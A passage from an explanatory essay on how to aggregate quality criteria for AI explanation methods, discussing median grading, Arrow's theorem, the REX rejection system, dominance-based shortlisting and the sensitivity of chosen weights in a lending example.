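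People may find it easier to compare grades. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) suggests that scientists use the same scale, such as Excellent, Good, Fair and Poor, to grade each theory on every criterion. The overall grade is the median, and further rules break ties. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* also proposes shared grades as a way around Arrow's theorem. If an explanation needs a score of at least 0.9 for Excellent, 0.7 for Good and 0.5 for Fair, and anything lower is Poor, then A gets Excellent, Poor and Good, so its median is Good. B and C both have a median of Fair, so A wins.

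The median is less sensitive than the mean to a mistake in one grade. But evaluators still have to decide where to set the boundaries between grades, and the weights can still change the result. If stability has 60% of the weight, the weighted median is always the stability grade, so stability almost alone determines the ranking, and C wins.

Boyer-Kassem shows that infinitely many rules satisfy his basic conditions when the input is grades instead of rankings. He argues for the median partly because it limits the effect of errors. Okasha makes a similar point about numerical scores. Using them can avoid Arrow's theorem, but then Kuhn's problem returns, because many rules are acceptable and there is no neutral way to choose between them. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out composite scores, but A, B and C can each win under a defensible rule, so whoever publishes a composite needs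 to justify the rule as well as the measurements.

### Rejecting explanations that are not good enough

Sometimes the lender only needs to know whether a particular explanation is good enough to send, not which explanation is best. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents REX, a system that predicts the quality of each explanation. If the predicted quality falls below a threshold, REX withholds both the explanation and the model's output, and a person makes the decision instead.

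REX learns from examples labelled as high or low quality. In the main experiments, an explanation counted as high quality only if it passed on faithfulness, stability and plausibility, so an excellent score on one could not make up for failing another. The least faithful 10% and the least stable 10% failed, and a computer simulated human judgements of plausibility. On five datasets, REX gave a randomly chosen high-quality explanation a better score than a randomly chosen low-quality one between 67% and 99% of the time. It did better than versions that relied on only one of the three properties.

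These pass marks are relative, so the worst 10% of explanations fail on faithfulness and the rest pass, whether the whole set is very faithful or poor. They suit a lender that wants to send its weakest cases to staff, but they do not show that the remaining explanations are good enough. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the rejection threshold either by how many decisions people have time to make or by the share of low-quality explanations in the training examples.

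They also tested REX on football fans' ratings of explanations of a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a given shot. The experiment covered 1,050 explanations, each rated by five people, and an average below 3 out of 5 counted as low quality. REX ranked a high-quality explanation above a low-quality one 64% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best system and 50% for guessing. These results exclude explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly. The ratings also measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

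Requiring plausibility could hide a model's faults. The husky heatmap, for example, would probably be rejected, even though it is evidence of the classifier's fault. Withholding the classifier's answer would be sensible, but a rejected explanation should still go to someone responsible for the model.

### A profile, a shortlist or chosen weights

Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting a full profile, which keeps the scores separate and so needs none of these rules. The profile shows that A is very faithful but unstable, which a total of 0.65 would hide. But it doesn't determine which method to use, and someone who picks A after reading it has still weighed the properties, without stating how.

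The lender can shorten the list without weighting the properties by discarding each method that another method beats on every property. This follows from the second of Arrow's conditions, which is hard to dispute. In Klein and colleagues' image results, DeepLIFT had a better average rank than Kernel SHAP for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, so a lender choosing on those three averages could discard Kernel SHAP. Discarding such methods first would also have removed the two useless methods whose addition made B overtake A.

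This step eliminates none of A, B and C, and it eliminates fewer methods as the number of properties grows. If each comparison were a coin toss, a method would have a 1 in 8 chance of beating another on every property with three properties, and a 1 in 4,096 chance with twelve. The step can also discard the wrong method if the gaps are within the margin of error, or if the losing method is better on something that nobody measured, such as whether applicants understand its explanations.

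The lender then has to set minimum standards or weights according to what the explanations are for. A refused applicant who will act on a single letter needs it to be true, so the lender might require a faithfulness of at least 0.9, which only A meets. A compliance officer who compares letters sent to similar applicants has more reason to care about stability. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, she would choose C if she accepted its faithfulness of 0.55.

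Setting the weights before seeing the results makes it harder to choose them to suit a favoured method. The lender can also report how much the weights could change before a different method won. If faithfulness and compactness have equal weights, A wins as long as stability has less than about 37% of the total, and C wins above that. The plain mean gives stability 33%, so a small increase in its weight would make C the winner, which readers could not tell from A's score of 0.65 alone.
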